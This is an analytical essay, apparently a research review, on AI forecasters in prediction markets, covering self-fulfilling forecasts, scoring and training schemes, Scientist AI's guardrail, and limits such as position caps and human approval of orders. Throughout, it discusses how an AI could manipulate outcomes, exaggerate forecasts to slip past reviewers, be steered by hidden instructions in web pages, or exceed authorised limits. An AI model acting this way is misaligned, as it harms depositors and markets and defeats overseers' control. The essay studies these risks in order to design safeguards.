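Oesterheld and colleagues describe training procedures with a related weakness. The AI repeatedly adjusts its forecast to fit what happened after the last one, and is not rewarded for influencing the result. If it first forecasts a 30% chance of bank failure, banks fail 10% of the time and it settles on 10%. If it starts at 60%, they fail 98% of the time and it settles on 98%. An unlucky starting forecast can therefore produce a bank run, even though nothing in the procedure favours one.

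Myopia is a weaker property that might be easier to get. A myopic forecaster tries to make each prediction as accurate as possible without considering how it affects later predictions. Rubi and Johannes think many training methods might produce myopia by default, though they are unsure. Myopia would stop an AI from giving a bad forecast today to make next year easier to predict. But it wouldn't protect the bank, which a single forecast could harm, because a myopic AI that understood the effect of that forecast would still publish 98%.

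### Setting forecasters against one another

Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes that two or more forecasters compete for accuracy in a zero-sum game, in which one can gain only what the others lose. With two AIs, each could receive its own score minus the other's. If both forecast a 98% chance that the bank will fail and it does, each receives zero. They also receive zero if both forecast a 10% chance and the bank survives, so neither gains from a more predictable world.

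Subtracting one AI's score from the other's doesn't stop a bank run if the rival has already published 98% and depositors are withdrawing their money, because an AI that then said 10% would score worse than its rival. Hudson's mechanism relies on conditional forecasts instead. The newspaper privately asks both AIs how likely the bank is to fail if the newspaper prints 10%, and if it prints 98%. Both AIs answer 10% to the first question and 98% to the second. The newspaper wants the bank to survive, so it prints 10%.

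A single AI would have a reason to lie here. It could claim that the bank was almost certain to fail if the newspaper printed 10%. If the newspaper believed this and printed 98%, the AI would get the better score, and nobody would find out what would have happened if it had printed 10%. Hudson proves that when two AIs are in zero-sum competition, neither has an incentive to influence which option the decision maker chooses, and that no other kind of joint scoring achieves this.

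The experiments so far are small. In a toy environment that rewarded performative predictions, models trained on the zero-sum objective did not learn to make them. Zero-sum training also removed the behavior from a model that already had it, faster and more thoroughly than taking away the reward did.

In practice, the rivals would need to know roughly the same things. If one AI knows more than the other about what will happen after the newspaper prints 98%, it expects to win on that question, so it would prefer the newspaper to print 98%. Two copies of one model would know the same things, but they might also make the same mistakes, and their scores would still cancel out when they did. The competition gives each copy a reason to correct the other, which works if both care mainly about their scores but fails if they share some other goal and would both rather see the bank fail.

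### Training that never sees the consequences

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes part of Scientist AI, a design from the research organisation LawZero, and a way of training it intended to prevent the AI from acquiring a stake. The core of the design is a Predictor that learns to estimate how likely a statement is to be true, given a fixed set of data and some broad starting assumptions. The data separate claims from facts. For example, they might record as an observation that a bank's chairman called deposits safe, but the Predictor must infer whether they were safe. This should discourage it from imitating people who write to persuade.

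Training must not reward, penalise or select a version of the Predictor because of the effects of its answers. If a bank fails after a forecast, developers may add the failure to the data for a later training run, but they must not use it to grade the Predictor that made the forecast.

Bengio and colleagues rule out choosing between versions of an AI by their errors after deployment. Suppose a company publishes forecasts from five versions and keeps the one with the best record. If one version's forecasts cause the bank runs they predict, that version may well have the best record. The rule is demanding, because developers who pick a bot by its results on live tournament questions would also break it, even though a tournament forecast probably changes very few events.

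The Predictor can still forecast its own influence. It can estimate how likely the bank is to fail if the newspaper prints 98%, as it would for the effect of any other action. Ordinary code around it, called the scaffold, uses these estimates to look for self-consistent forecasts. If the scaffold finds several, it chooses between them by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as preferring the one that leads to the least harm. For the bank with the 50% threshold, it would find 10% and 98% and publish 10%. If it finds none, it can publish the forecast that comes closest to being self-consistent.

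The scaffold also includes a guardrail, which compares the risk of a specified harm if the AI publishes with the risk if it stays silent. It measures the difference in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). If the bank's risk of failure is 10% when the AI says nothing, publishing a forecast of 98% would raise the log-odds of failure from −2.2 to 3.9. That is an increase of 6.1, so a guardrail with a threshold of 1 would withhold the forecast.

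All this depends on the Predictor estimating the risks honestly. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would still raise the log-odds of the harm by more than a set limit. Their main theorem is

chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

When randomly initialised Predictors are grouped by how far their answers are from the ideal ones, R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that the trained Predictor is dangerous would be at most one in a million.

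The proof takes a few lines of algebra, and the argument depends on the reasons for thinking that C and R are small. C should be small because training never rewards a Predictor for causing harm, so it could favour the dangerous ones only by accident. R should be small because serious harm usually takes many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a guardrail on a mental health chatbot that would have to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users. If one Predictor in 100 made each error and the errors were independent, the share of Predictors making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. They give this figure only to illustrate scale, and the theorem does not assume independence.

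One bad estimate of how depositors will react to a forecast might be enough to cause a bank run. If one Predictor in 100 made that error, R would be 1% and the theorem would be little reassurance. Bengio and colleagues limit their argument to harms that a single mistaken prediction is unlikely to cause. So the theorem is much more relevant to an AI that deceives people over months than to a single alarming forecast, which the scaffold and guardrail would have to catch.

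Bengio and colleagues acknowledge other limits to the argument. Nobody can compute C or R directly. Tests could show that R is large but could not prove that it is small. The data and starting assumptions must be neutral, and the data may not contain enough information to recognise a hazard. The theorem covers one Predictor at a time, so it doesn't settle what happens when two newspapers each use one. Bengio and colleagues also describe what the software that separates claims from facts must do, but have not supplied a finished algorithm.

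*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post about the earlier plan, objects that useful answers can be dangerous even if the system has no goals. If asked how to cure cancer, the system might describe steps that include building an AI agent. Bengio and colleagues partly accept this danger, since they say people could still misuse an honest Predictor or make it part of an agent. The post also argues that a system that never acts will struggle to learn what causes what. A commenter replied that it could make some progress with simple assumptions, such as that causes generally come before their effects.

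### What a bet adds to a forecast

A scored forecast, like a bet, can give an AI a reason to cause the outcome it predicted. Once the AI has published a 98% chance that the bank will fail, it scores −0.02 if the bank fails and −3.91 if the bank survives, so it would gain from making the bank fail. A trading ban doesn't remove this incentive. But an AI that can only publish forecasts has few ways to act on it other than through the forecasts themselves, and its developer decides how much the score matters.

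A bet adds money and a larger incentive to influence the outcome, and the company running the AI may share that incentive. If the company only publishes forecasts, it mainly wants to be right. It might still prefer a self-fulfilling forecast, but it has less reason to care which self-fulfilling forecast it publishes.

Trading also offers anonymity. The newspaper's readers know whose forecast they are reading, so they can check the forecaster's record, compare the forecast with others and ask who benefits. A price on Polymarket doesn't show who moved it, so the AI could influence people who would never knowingly take its advice, whereas a published forecast mainly influences people who trust its source.

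However, an AI that only publishes forecasts can exaggerate without losing money. In the market with b = 10,000, moving the price from 50 to 70 cents when the true chance was 50% cost an average of $872. Publishing 70% in the same situation lowers the expected logarithmic score by 0.087 points, which is the same loss before multiplying by b. A trader who keeps exaggerating runs out of money, but a forecaster can keep publishing however low its score falls. Other traders also have a financial reason to correct a wrong price. Rivals can publish better forecasts, but a wrong forecast stays as it is until its publisher withdraws it.

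A bet also adds little to the influence of an AI that people already consult. If millions of depositors ask the same chatbot whether their bank is safe, its answer could matter more than any contract on the subject. Researchers who study performative prediction call this kind of influence performative power, and a trading ban would not limit it.

A market without AI traders could also start a bank run. Oesterheld and colleagues show that when every trader has little weight in the market, the price ends up close to a self-consistent forecast. For the bank with the 50% threshold, the price could be about 10 cents or 98 cents, and 98 cents might frighten depositors as much as a newspaper would.

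The most worrying arrangement is an AI that can both bet and publish. Suppose shares that pay $1 if the bank fails cost 10 cents, and enough are for sale. The AI buys 100,000 of them for $10,000 and then publishes its forecast of a 98% chance of failure. The shares are now worth $98,000 on average. Barring the AI from trading would remove this profit unless its operator or anyone else who saw the forecast early bought the shares instead.

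People may already have tried something similar with a poll. Before Michigan's 2018 Senate race, an unknown firm called Delphi Analytica released a poll showing the musician Kid Rock leading Senator Debbie Stabenow by 30% to 26%. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)* reports that nobody could tell whether the poll was real. The next day, shares in Stabenow's re-election on the exchange PredictIt fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 before closing at 70. Anyone who knew about the poll in advance could have sold at 78 cents and bought back at 63. The political scientist Michael McDonald thought that the people behind the poll mainly wanted to fool journalists, and only secondarily to move the market. A statement on the firm's behalf denied that it existed to move markets.

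## How could designers limit an AI's participation, and what would each limit achieve?

A designer could ban an AI forecaster from trading completely, let it trade only with play money, have a person approve each order, or cap the number of shares it holds. These limits have very different effects on money, prices and the AI's stake in the outcome, and several do less than they appear to.

### Where the idea comes from

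The proposal to keep AI systems out of prediction markets does not seem to have a founding paper, and the case for it draws on broader arguments about limiting what AI systems can do. The closest of these comes from the original plan for Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) by Bengio, Cohen and colleagues.

The plan, which builds on ideas from the researchers David Krueger and Max Tegmark, describes three pillars of agency. Affordances are the actions a system can take. Goal-directedness is a drive to bring about some outcomes rather than others. Intelligence is knowledge and the ability to reason with it. Bengio and colleagues claim that an AI needs all three to pose the dangers they describe, so removing any one would prevent most kinds of loss of control. They give the example of a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but cannot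 act on the world.

A trading account adds to two of these pillars. Placing an order is an affordance, and holding a bet can give an AI a preference about the world. An AI that earns points only for accuracy starts out with no reason to favour either candidate. Once it owns 800 "yes" shares on candidate A, it will have $800 more if A wins. (This matters only if the AI cares about its balance, and a published forecast can create a similar preference through its score.)

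Still, the argument supports a trading ban less than it might seem to, because it concerns removing a whole pillar, and a trading account is only one affordance among many. An ordinary AI agent without an account can still do a great deal if it can send email, browse the web and run code. Scientist AI is far more restricted. It can only compute probabilities, and its training is supposed to keep it from having goals, so its design already rules out trading.

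In the same plan, Bengio and colleagues also argue for nearly the opposite approach. They think some narrow AI agents could be safe enough to use if designers confined their actions to a specific domain, such as driving a car. A designer could apply this to trading by giving an AI a trading account and almost nothing else. The agents in *Prediction Arena* were close to this. They could trade, search the web and keep notes, but they had no access to files or a command line, and the surrounding software rejected calls to unapproved tools. Such agents could hardly email a reporter or warm a thermometer, but they could still move a price by trading.

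Researchers at Google DeepMind have come closest to explicitly proposing a market restriction. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets where AI agents trade with one another. The sandbox is permeable to the extent that events inside it affect the human economy, or the reverse. They fear that a permeable sandbox could spread a crisis like the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated traders are thought to have set off a sudden collapse in share prices. They suggest, among other measures, a separate currency for AI agents, with some human oversight wherever people exchange it for ordinary money.

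*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), a second paper from the group, says more bluntly that the agents' market must be "separated from the open internet, real-world financial systems, and critical infrastructure". Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues also want people to check an agent's financial transactions before these affect the outside world. But they mainly worry that many modest AI agents could combine into a system with abilities that none of them has alone, and they hope to use markets to steer such agents. This concern differs from the risk that a single good AI forecaster could gain influence by trading on Kalshi.

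They also accept that a completely sealed sandbox would be useless because it couldn't affect the real world. No single company can decide how permeable the agent economy is. For example, if one developer keeps its AI off Polymarket, other developers' AIs can still trade there.

### What each limit is meant to do

The table lists the limits roughly from strictest to loosest and shows how each would affect an AI's influence through trading if the limit worked as intended.

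| Limit | Money | Power over prices | Stake in the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trading | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| Play money | Removed | Remains if people read the price | Remains if developers reward winnings |
| Simulated bets | Removed | Removed | Remains if developers reward winnings on future events |
| Human approval of orders | Mostly unchanged | Reduced if reviewers spot manipulation | Reduced if reviewers spot risky bets |
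| Barred questions | Slightly reduced | Slightly reduced | Removed where the bar applies |
| Position cap | Reduced | Capped in each market | Capped in each market |
| Profits removed | Cannot compound | Cannot grow with winnings | Unchanged |
| Named account, delayed orders | Reduced | Could rise or fall | Mostly unchanged |

### No trading, play money and simulated bets

A complete ban on trading would limit an AI's influence to its published forecasts, but to enforce the ban, designers would have to withhold more than the trading tool. Polymarket's accounts are pseudonymous, so an AI with a web browser and control of some digital currency might be able to open an account without help.

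Restricting an AI to play money would stop it from making a real profit, but it could still move prices. Rasooly and Rozzi moved prices on Manifold for weeks with bets worth about $2 or less, so an AI with a play-money account there could influence anyone who reads the site. If developers train an AI to increase its balance, it would also have as much reason to change an outcome for worthless points as for dollars.

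A private market would keep outsiders from seeing the price. *Prediction Arena* suggests running a market in which every trader is an AI, to study how such traders combine information. A designer could run such a market with play money and no public display. But if the operator then publishes the final price as a forecast, bank depositors may react to it as they would to any other forecast.

Designers could limit an AI to simulated bets, which never reach an exchange. A program records the market price when the AI places a bet and later calculates what the bet would have earned. The AI therefore can't make money or influence prices through its bets. *Prediction Arena* tested four newer models this way for three days in March.

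Another flaw in that test, and one that is easy to build into a simulation, was that simulated orders always went through. In the live trading, orders often failed because nobody was offering shares at the right price. The highest return that the benchmark reports, 6.02% in three days, came from one of the simulated accounts.

Such a flaw can have a large effect. Suppose "yes" costs 50 cents, A's true chance is 60% and the AI spends $5,108. A simulation that fills the whole order at 50 cents gives the AI 10,216 shares and an expected profit of about $1,022. In the real market with b = 10,000, the AI would get only 8,473 shares for the same money, push the price to 70 cents and have an expected loss of about $24. An AI trained in that simulation would learn to bet far too much. The designer can avoid this by charging the AI what the market maker's formula, or a recorded order book, would have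 charged.

Simulated bets on past events give an AI no reason to interfere. But if developers train an AI on simulated bets about future events and select for profit, they create the same pressure to steer the world that Bengio and colleagues wanted to avoid in training the Predictor.

### A person who approves each order

Designers could require a person to approve every order. The number of orders may be manageable at first, since the busiest model in *Prediction Arena*, Claude Opus 4.5, made 886 trades in 57 days, or about 16 a day. Judging them is harder. If each order took an hour to check, an AI that bets on 200 markets a week would keep five people busy full time, and a skilled forecaster may need several hours to decide whether a price is wrong.

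Tomašev and colleagues at DeepMind doubt that people could keep up with more active systems. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, they note that AI agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, so real-time human oversight will often be impossible. They propose automated overseers that flag suspicious activity, a second automated layer that can temporarily freeze an account or transaction, and human experts for the hardest cases. In their other paper, they add that a highly capable system might deliberately overwhelm or manipulate its human reviewers.

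Reviewers can't tell from an order to buy 800 shares whether the AI wants profit or a higher price. They could ask for the AI's probability first and reject any purchase at a higher price. An AI that stated 60% could not push the price to 70 cents. It could claim to believe 70%, but if it did this regularly, events it called 70% likely would happen only 60% of the time. Reviewers would need about a hundred such forecasts to tell exaggeration from bad luck, so an AI that exaggerated only when it mattered would probably avoid detection.

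Outcome manipulation is even harder to detect from the orders alone. A reviewer who approves a bet that a press briefing will be short may not know that the AI has also written to reporters. The reviewer would need to see the AI's other actions and have the authority to stop them. Requiring approval does little to limit the money earned from trading, because a reviewer who works for the operator has no obvious reason to refuse a profitable order.

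### Questions the AI could affect

A designer could let the AI trade on most events but bar it from trading on those it could influence. This limit is meant to keep the AI from having a stake in outcomes it could affect, but the AI could still make money or move prices in thousands of other markets.

Deciding which markets belong on the list is the hard part. In *Prediction Arena*, the 29 series of Kalshi markets open to the agents included one on AI model rankings, even though the agents ran on models from companies that compete in such rankings. Those agents had no obvious means of changing a ranking, but an AI that could also publish reviews or run large numbers of automated tests might be able to.

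A designer who restricts an AI to certain subjects needs to check whether it could influence anything that decides the payout, including the data source and the people who make the ruling. This applies even to weather, which looks like a much safer subject and accounted for between 71% and 97% of each model's settled bets on Kalshi. The Paris temperature contracts depended on a single sensor, and someone may have warmed it because that was easier than predicting the weather.

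The list also goes out of date whenever the AI gets a new tool. An AI that had little influence on a software release when it could only search the web has a lot once it can edit the code. The list can miss related contracts too. An AI barred from betting on whether a product will be late might still bet on whether a rival's product will come out first.

Barring traders from questions whose outcomes they can affect can exclude those who know most. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (2014) points out that traders sometimes have better information because they can affect the event. An AI that manages a software project may know better than anyone when the software will be ready. Its operator could still ask for a forecast and pay for it under Shi and colleagues' scheme, in which a late release never earns the forecaster more than an on-time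 one.

### A cap on holdings

A position cap limits how many shares a trader can hold in one market. Prediction markets have used such caps on human traders. Smart and colleagues report that PredictIt limited each trader to $3,500 per market as of 2025, and that much of the evidence that prediction markets are accurate comes from exchanges with similar limits. For election markets, they think regulators should consider limits on trade size or total budgets where these are enforceable.

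Suppose the cap is 800 shares in the market with b = 10,000, and the price starts at 50 cents. If the AI buys all 800, then y/b is 0.08 and the new price is

e^0.08 / (e^0.08 + 1) = 0.52

The AI pays $408 and moves the price by only two cents. If it could then raise A's chance of winning by 20 percentage points, its shares would be worth $160 more on average (800 × $0.20). It would have no financial reason to spend more than that on interfering. If other traders pushed the price back to 50 cents, the AI could not buy again, so the cap also prevents the daily manipulation that would have cost about $153,000 over a month.

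The cap is less effective against very cheap interference. It would have to be 250 shares or fewer to rule out the earlier $5 action that raises the probability by two points.

The cap also reduces profit by less than it reduces the number of shares bought, because the first shares an AI buys are the most profitable. If A's true chance is 60%, an AI without a cap buys 4,055 shares and would make an average of $201. With the cap, it buys about a fifth as many shares and would make an average of $72, more than a third as much. Over the 6,000 markets in the earlier example, its expected profit would fall from $1.2 million to about $432,000. A designer who wants to limit the AI's earnings therefore needs a limit on the whole account as well as on each market.

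A cap on shares limits an agent's stake in the outcome more consistently than a cap on dollars, because each winning share pays $1 whatever it cost. *Prediction Arena* allowed each agent to put up to 15% of its account into one market, or $1,500 at the start. That buys 3,000 shares at 50 cents each but 75,000 at two cents, if enough are for sale. Raising the outcome's probability by 20 percentage points would add $600 to the expected payout of the 3,000 shares and $15,000 to that of the 75,000.

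A cap that keeps an AI from moving the price much in a large market may fail to do so in a small one. With b at 1,000 instead of 10,000, the 800 shares would take the price from 50 to 69 cents. *Prediction Arena* reports that its agents' holdings were too small to materially influence prices. This may be true of the busier markets, but orders often failed for lack of sellers, which suggests that some markets were thin. In the market with b = 10,000, an agent could have used its $1,500 to move the price from 50 to 57 cents. A designer could therefore limit both the number of shares and how far the AI's orders may move the price.

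An AI that stays under the cap in each market can still build a large bet on one event by trading in several related markets. It could hold 800 shares on candidate A winning the election, another 800 on A's party winning, and more on A winning each important state. In *Prediction Arena*, one model lost 9% of its account in one session when several related bets settled against it, even though each bet was subject to the 15% limit. The designer has to group related markets and cap the AI's total gain from any one outcome.

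### Ten copies of the same AI

People can run many copies of an AI, so a cap on each copy does not limit their combined holdings. If ten copies each buy 800 "yes" shares in the market with b = 10,000, they hold 8,000 shares and the price rises to about 69 cents. A 20-point change in the outcome is then worth $1,600 to them together. To keep the original bound, the ten copies would have to share one 800-share cap, or 80 shares each.

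If copies trading honestly all believed that A's chance was 60%, they would stop buying at 60 cents, when about five of them had reached their caps. The copies would push the price to 69 cents only if they believed A's chance was at least 69% or wanted to raise the price. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so an honest error could easily raise the price as much as a deliberate attempt to do so.

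Whether the copies would work together to change the outcome depends on each copy's goal. A copy that aimed to increase only its own account would spend up to $160 on a 20-point change, and the other nine would benefit without spending anything. A copy that aimed to increase the total across all ten accounts would spend up to $1,600 on the same change.

Enforcing a shared cap requires knowing which accounts belong to copies of the same AI. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues propose giving every agent an unforgeable identifier linked to its owner's verified legal identity. Agents would need one to enter the market, as would any agents they helped create. Stopping one owner from posing as many people is a separate problem. *Virtual Agent Economies* discusses systems that check whether a real and unique person is behind each account, for example by scanning an iris or asking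 existing members to vouch for newcomers.

Such checks would stop one person from opening ten accounts under false names, but not ten people from lending their accounts to the same AI. Ten strangers might also separately pay for access to a popular model and let it trade for them. Each account would have a genuine owner, but the effect on the price would be the same as if one trader held all the shares. The exchange may not know which model is behind each account, and the developer may know which customers use its model to trade but not what they hold elsewhere. If the model's weights are public, anyone can run a copy, and the developer may not know that the copy exists.

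### Taking the winnings away

Designers could also remove the AI's profits so that it never trades with more than its starting money. Suppose an operator resets the account to $10,000 after every bet. With a ten-point advantage on 50-cent shares, the AI bets $2,000 each time and gains $400 on average. After 544 bets, the operator has collected about $218,000. If the AI had kept its winnings and the market had been deep enough, it would typically have ended up with about $570 million, or 57,000 times its starting money.

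Real markets would stop that growth long before then, so removing profits makes the most difference while the account is small compared with the market. Removing profits also keeps the AI's winnings from increasing its influence on the price, as long as the other traders replace what they lose.

*Prediction Arena* applied only part of this restriction. Its agents could not borrow or transfer money between accounts, but they kept their winnings. The best account reached $11,554.85 before falling back. The cap on each market was a percentage of the account, so it rose too, from $1,500 to about $1,733. A cap fixed in shares would not have grown with the account.

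An operator who takes an AI's profits should be cautious about replacing its losses, because an AI whose account is always refilled to $10,000 can keep losing money to move prices. Without refills, $10,000 covers about 11 moves from 50 to 70 cents, at an expected loss of $872 each.

Taking the winnings away leaves the AI's stake in open bets unchanged. If developers reward it for the $400 profit, it has as much reason to influence the outcome as if the money stayed in the account. The operator still profits from the trading and may want to expand it. An operator who committed in advance to giving the money away would have less reason to expand the trading.

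### Named accounts and slower orders

The loosest approach is to let the AI trade freely but publicly label its orders. This would address one of the main complaints about anonymous trading, and investigators could link an unusual bet to a suspicious event more quickly.

But if the AI has a good record, other traders might copy it. If they matched its purchases share for share, an order for 800 shares would raise the price to 54 cents instead of 52. In simulations by Smart and colleagues, a rich, biased bettor distorted the price more, and for longer, when other traders followed the market price. Disclosure could therefore increase the AI's power over prices, particularly if it is honest most of the time.

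If the exchange showed the AI's buy order for an hour before carrying it out, traders who trusted the AI could buy the cheap shares first. The AI would make less money, but the price would still rise. Traders who suspected manipulation would have time to prepare, and the operator could cancel an order that looked wrong. The AI could still hold its bet until the event, so the delay would hardly affect its reasons to interfere with the outcome.

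*Distributional AGI Safety* suggests slowing trading more selectively, with circuit breakers that respond to warning signs such as a sudden surge in transactions. They would first raise fees or limit how often particular agents can act, and in an emergency they would pause almost all of the agents' activity. This would help against a fast chain of automated trades, but an AI that bought 800 shares and waited probably wouldn't trigger the circuit breakers.

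### Who enforces the limit

The easiest way to impose a cap is to tell the AI never to hold more than 800 shares, which works if the AI understands and follows the rule. But a safety limit cannot depend on the AI's obedience, because in 2026, AI agents under test at leading companies repeatedly went beyond what their developers had authorised.

An obedient AI could also be tricked into breaking the rule. Tomašev and colleagues warn that agent traps, which are web pages or other material containing hidden instructions to an AI, could lead agents to make unauthorised payments. A trading AI that reads the news online is an obvious target, because anyone who could make it buy would know in advance that a price was about to rise.

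The operator of the account can enforce the cap with ordinary software. In *Prediction Arena*, the models traded only through a program that checked whether the account had enough money for each order and whether the order would exceed the 15% limit. The program would refuse a bet over the limit however persuasively a model argued for it. After every round of trading, the program also compared its records with the exchange's.

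An exchange can do the same for every account it knows belongs to an AI, which helps if the operator is careless or wants the AI to exceed the limit. But neither can control orders placed through a different account. If the AI also has a web browser and a way to pay, it could trade elsewhere, so the designer must limit those tools as well.

### When other people place the orders

Suppose a designer bars the AI from trading, but it publishes a 60% forecast for A while the market price is 50 cents. Readers who trust the forecast buy "yes" shares until the price reaches 60 cents. In the market with b = 10,000, they buy 4,055 shares and can expect a combined profit of $201. The AI has moved the price by ten cents, whereas it would have moved the price by only two cents if it had traded under the 800-share cap and published nothing.

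The ban does change who gets the money and who has a stake in the result. The readers now hold the shares, so a 20-point change in A's chances is worth $811 to them and nothing to the AI's account. They also risk their own money, so they have a good reason to stop following the AI if it exaggerates often enough to make them lose.

This separation is weaker when the operator trades. If the $2 million claim that Astral Codex Ten reported is true, the founder's bank balance and Kalshi's prices would have changed by much the same amount whether his AI made the trades or only advised him. A cap on the AI's own account achieves almost nothing if the operator can trade on its forecasts without limit, so the cap should cover the operator's accounts too.

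An AI with no trading tool could still trade in effect if it sent its probabilities to a simple program that buys whenever the market price is below the AI's forecast. Bengio and colleagues describe a general version of this problem in their plan for Scientist AI. Someone could repeatedly ask it what an agent would do to achieve a goal and have other software carry out the answers. The combined system would be an agent even though the AI only answered questions. For trading, it seems reasonable to treat any program that automatically turns the AI's forecasts into orders as part of the AI, and to apply the same limits to both.

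Other programs may respond to the price without receiving the forecast. Nechepurenko says that some trading programs and AI systems that manage investments already use prediction market prices to choose what to buy. A forecast could therefore move money in the stock market without anyone breaking a rule against AI trading on Polymarket. Human traders would act on the forecast, their orders would move the price, and the programs would trade stocks in response.

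A developer can at least prevent favoured customers from profiting first by releasing each forecast to everyone at the same time. This would be costly for companies that sell forecasts to hedge funds, because the funds pay partly for information that others don't have. The forecast could also still move the price. If readers trust the AI, the price will probably reach 60 cents faster when they all see the forecast at once.

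## What forecasting value would be lost if AI systems did not trade?

Trading could reward accuracy, provide feedback for training an AI, and incorporate the AI's information into a public price. A ban would sacrifice little forecasting value if scored forecasts, simulated bets or read-only access to prices could serve the same purposes. These alternatives can replace the reward and the feedback fairly well. The public price is harder to replace, mainly when an AI has information that its operator won't publish.

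### Rewards and feedback without an account

People want payment for careful forecasts because research takes time. An AI needs only training that favours accurate answers, which a score can provide. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), a language model reads a question, states a probability and, once the outcome is known, receives a penalty equal to its squared error (the Brier score).

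The method works at a larger scale too. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes training a model on about 50,000 forecasting questions. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares five proper scoring rules as rewards for the same model, and most of the trained versions beat the untrained one. *AlphaBet* (2026) also mainly uses a proper scoring rule, the Brier score, to train its forecasting agents.

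Profit can measure an AI's forecasting skill less well than a forecasting score does. Suppose two AIs each buy 100 shares at 50 cents, one because it believes the chance is 51% and the other because it believes the chance is 99%. They make the same profit or loss, although one of them is badly wrong. An AI that agrees with the price doesn't trade, so it gets no feedback. Betting more when it disagrees more with the price would help, but profit would then also depend on how well the AI sizes its bets. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) reports that in a small replay of past markets, better rules for choosing and sizing bets materially improved the results, even though the forecaster stayed the same.

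An operator who wants to know whether an AI beats the market can check without trading. *Foresight Arena* (2026) compares each agent's forecast with the market's midpoint price at the deadline. For example, if the price is 50 cents and the AI correctly forecasts a 60% chance, its expected Brier penalty is 0.24 and the market's is 0.25.

Training can also use prices in place of the true probabilities, as in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026). This helps because single outcomes are noisy. An AI that correctly says 70% gets a penalty of 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, but it gets no penalty either way if its forecast is compared with a 70-cent price. But the AI also learns the market's mistakes, such as the political prices that Le found too close to 50 cents.

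An AI trained on past questions could learn to find leaked answers in search results instead of learning to forecast. For *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) saved web search results for 150 open questions, then repeated the searches after the events. For up to 92% of the questions, the new results nearly revealed the answer, even with filters meant to exclude later pages. Live trading avoids this problem, but so does recording forecasts on open questions and scoring them later.

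It's less clear how well the resulting skill transfers. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, point out that one such model has not been tested with real money or in expert tournaments. For someone who wants forecasts rather than profits, only the lack of tournament testing matters much.

### What an AI could add to a price

On average, market prices were still more accurate than AI forecasts in most of these comparisons. Tao and colleagues gave several models the same saved search results, and every model was less accurate than the market. Where the gap was large, missing public information explained nearly three times as much of it as misreading information did. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) reports that the average forecast of many models had about twice the market's Brier score, a measure of forecast error, and suggests that traders do better because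 they keep reacting to news and to one another.

A less accurate forecaster can still improve a price if it makes different mistakes. Suppose an event's true chance is 70%, the price is 60 cents and the AI says 85%. The AI is further off than the price, but their average, 72.5%, is closer than either. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI built at the investment firm Bridgewater on 1,610 questions from busy markets. The AI was slightly less accurate than the market price, but a combination of the two was more accurate than the price alone. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) found the same for contracts on which words companies would use in earnings calls. In Tao and colleagues' test, though, blends of model and price were slightly less accurate than the price alone, so the benefit isn't dependable.

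The loss may be greatest where traders are unsure. *TimeSeek* (2026) found that models did best relative to the market when prices were near 50 cents, and worst when traders strongly agreed. An AI may also find things that people don't bother to check. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) describes seven Kalshi contracts on how much rain and snow would fall in Dallas in January. A model added a storm forecast to the official total so far, and also found that the contracts' prices were inconsistent with one another.

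Combining the AI forecasts with the market prices required only reading the prices. Anyone who has both numbers can average them, and if the AI's forecast is public, human traders can correct the price. People who see only the price don't benefit from the forecast if the operator keeps it private and nobody trades on it.

### An experiment with scattered information

Hopes for prediction markets rest largely on the idea that a price can combine what many people separately know. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) tested whether a market of AI traders can do this. Three language models, each with £1,000, took turns trading with Hanson's automated market maker on whether a company's profits would exceed 1 million. The answer depended on three yes/no signals, such as whether sales in one country would pass a certain level. No trader saw all three signals, but together the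 traders always had enough information to work out the answer.

Galanis used four versions of the puzzle. The table shows the typical result with eight models in January 2026. It also shows how often the final price came within 10 cents of the truth for the four most capable January teams and for teams of newer models in April (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro).

| Version | Each trader saw | "Yes" paid if | Actual signals | Median price of the correct side, all January teams | Near the truth, top January teams | Near the truth, April teams |
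|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | One signal | At least two were yes | Yes, yes, yes | Almost $1 | 66.0% | 80.6% |
| Medium | One signal | All three were yes | Yes, yes, no | Almost $1 | 86.8% | 100% |
| Hard | One signal | All three were yes | Yes, yes, yes | $0.73 | 43.8% | 51.4% |
| Very hard | Two signals | Exactly two were yes | Yes, yes, yes | $0.50 | 22.2% | 16.7% |

In the easy version, the first trader sees one yes, calculates a 75% chance that the contract will pay, and moves the price to 75 cents. The second trader infers from this price that the first saw a yes. It also has a yes, so it knows the contract will pay and buys until the price is close to $1.

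The very hard version requires traders to learn from a price that doesn't move. There are three signals, and the contract pays only if exactly two are yes. Each trader sees every signal except one. The first trader sees two yeses and sets the price at 50 cents, because the missing signal could be either. The others can infer that it saw at least one yes, since two noes would have ruled out a payout. The second trader also sees two yeses and leaves the price alone. If the third signal had been a no, the second trader would have known that exactly two were yes and raised the price to $1. The third trader can therefore conclude that the signal it hasn't seen is a yes. All three signals are then yes and the contract won't pay, so the third trader should sell until the price is near zero.

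The models rarely got that far. Across all the January teams, 30.3% of the very hard markets ended at a price that strongly favored the wrong outcome. In April only 10.4% did, but 66.0% ended near 50 cents, where a reader learns nothing from the price. People in similar experiments also struggle with more than roughly two steps of reasoning about what others know.

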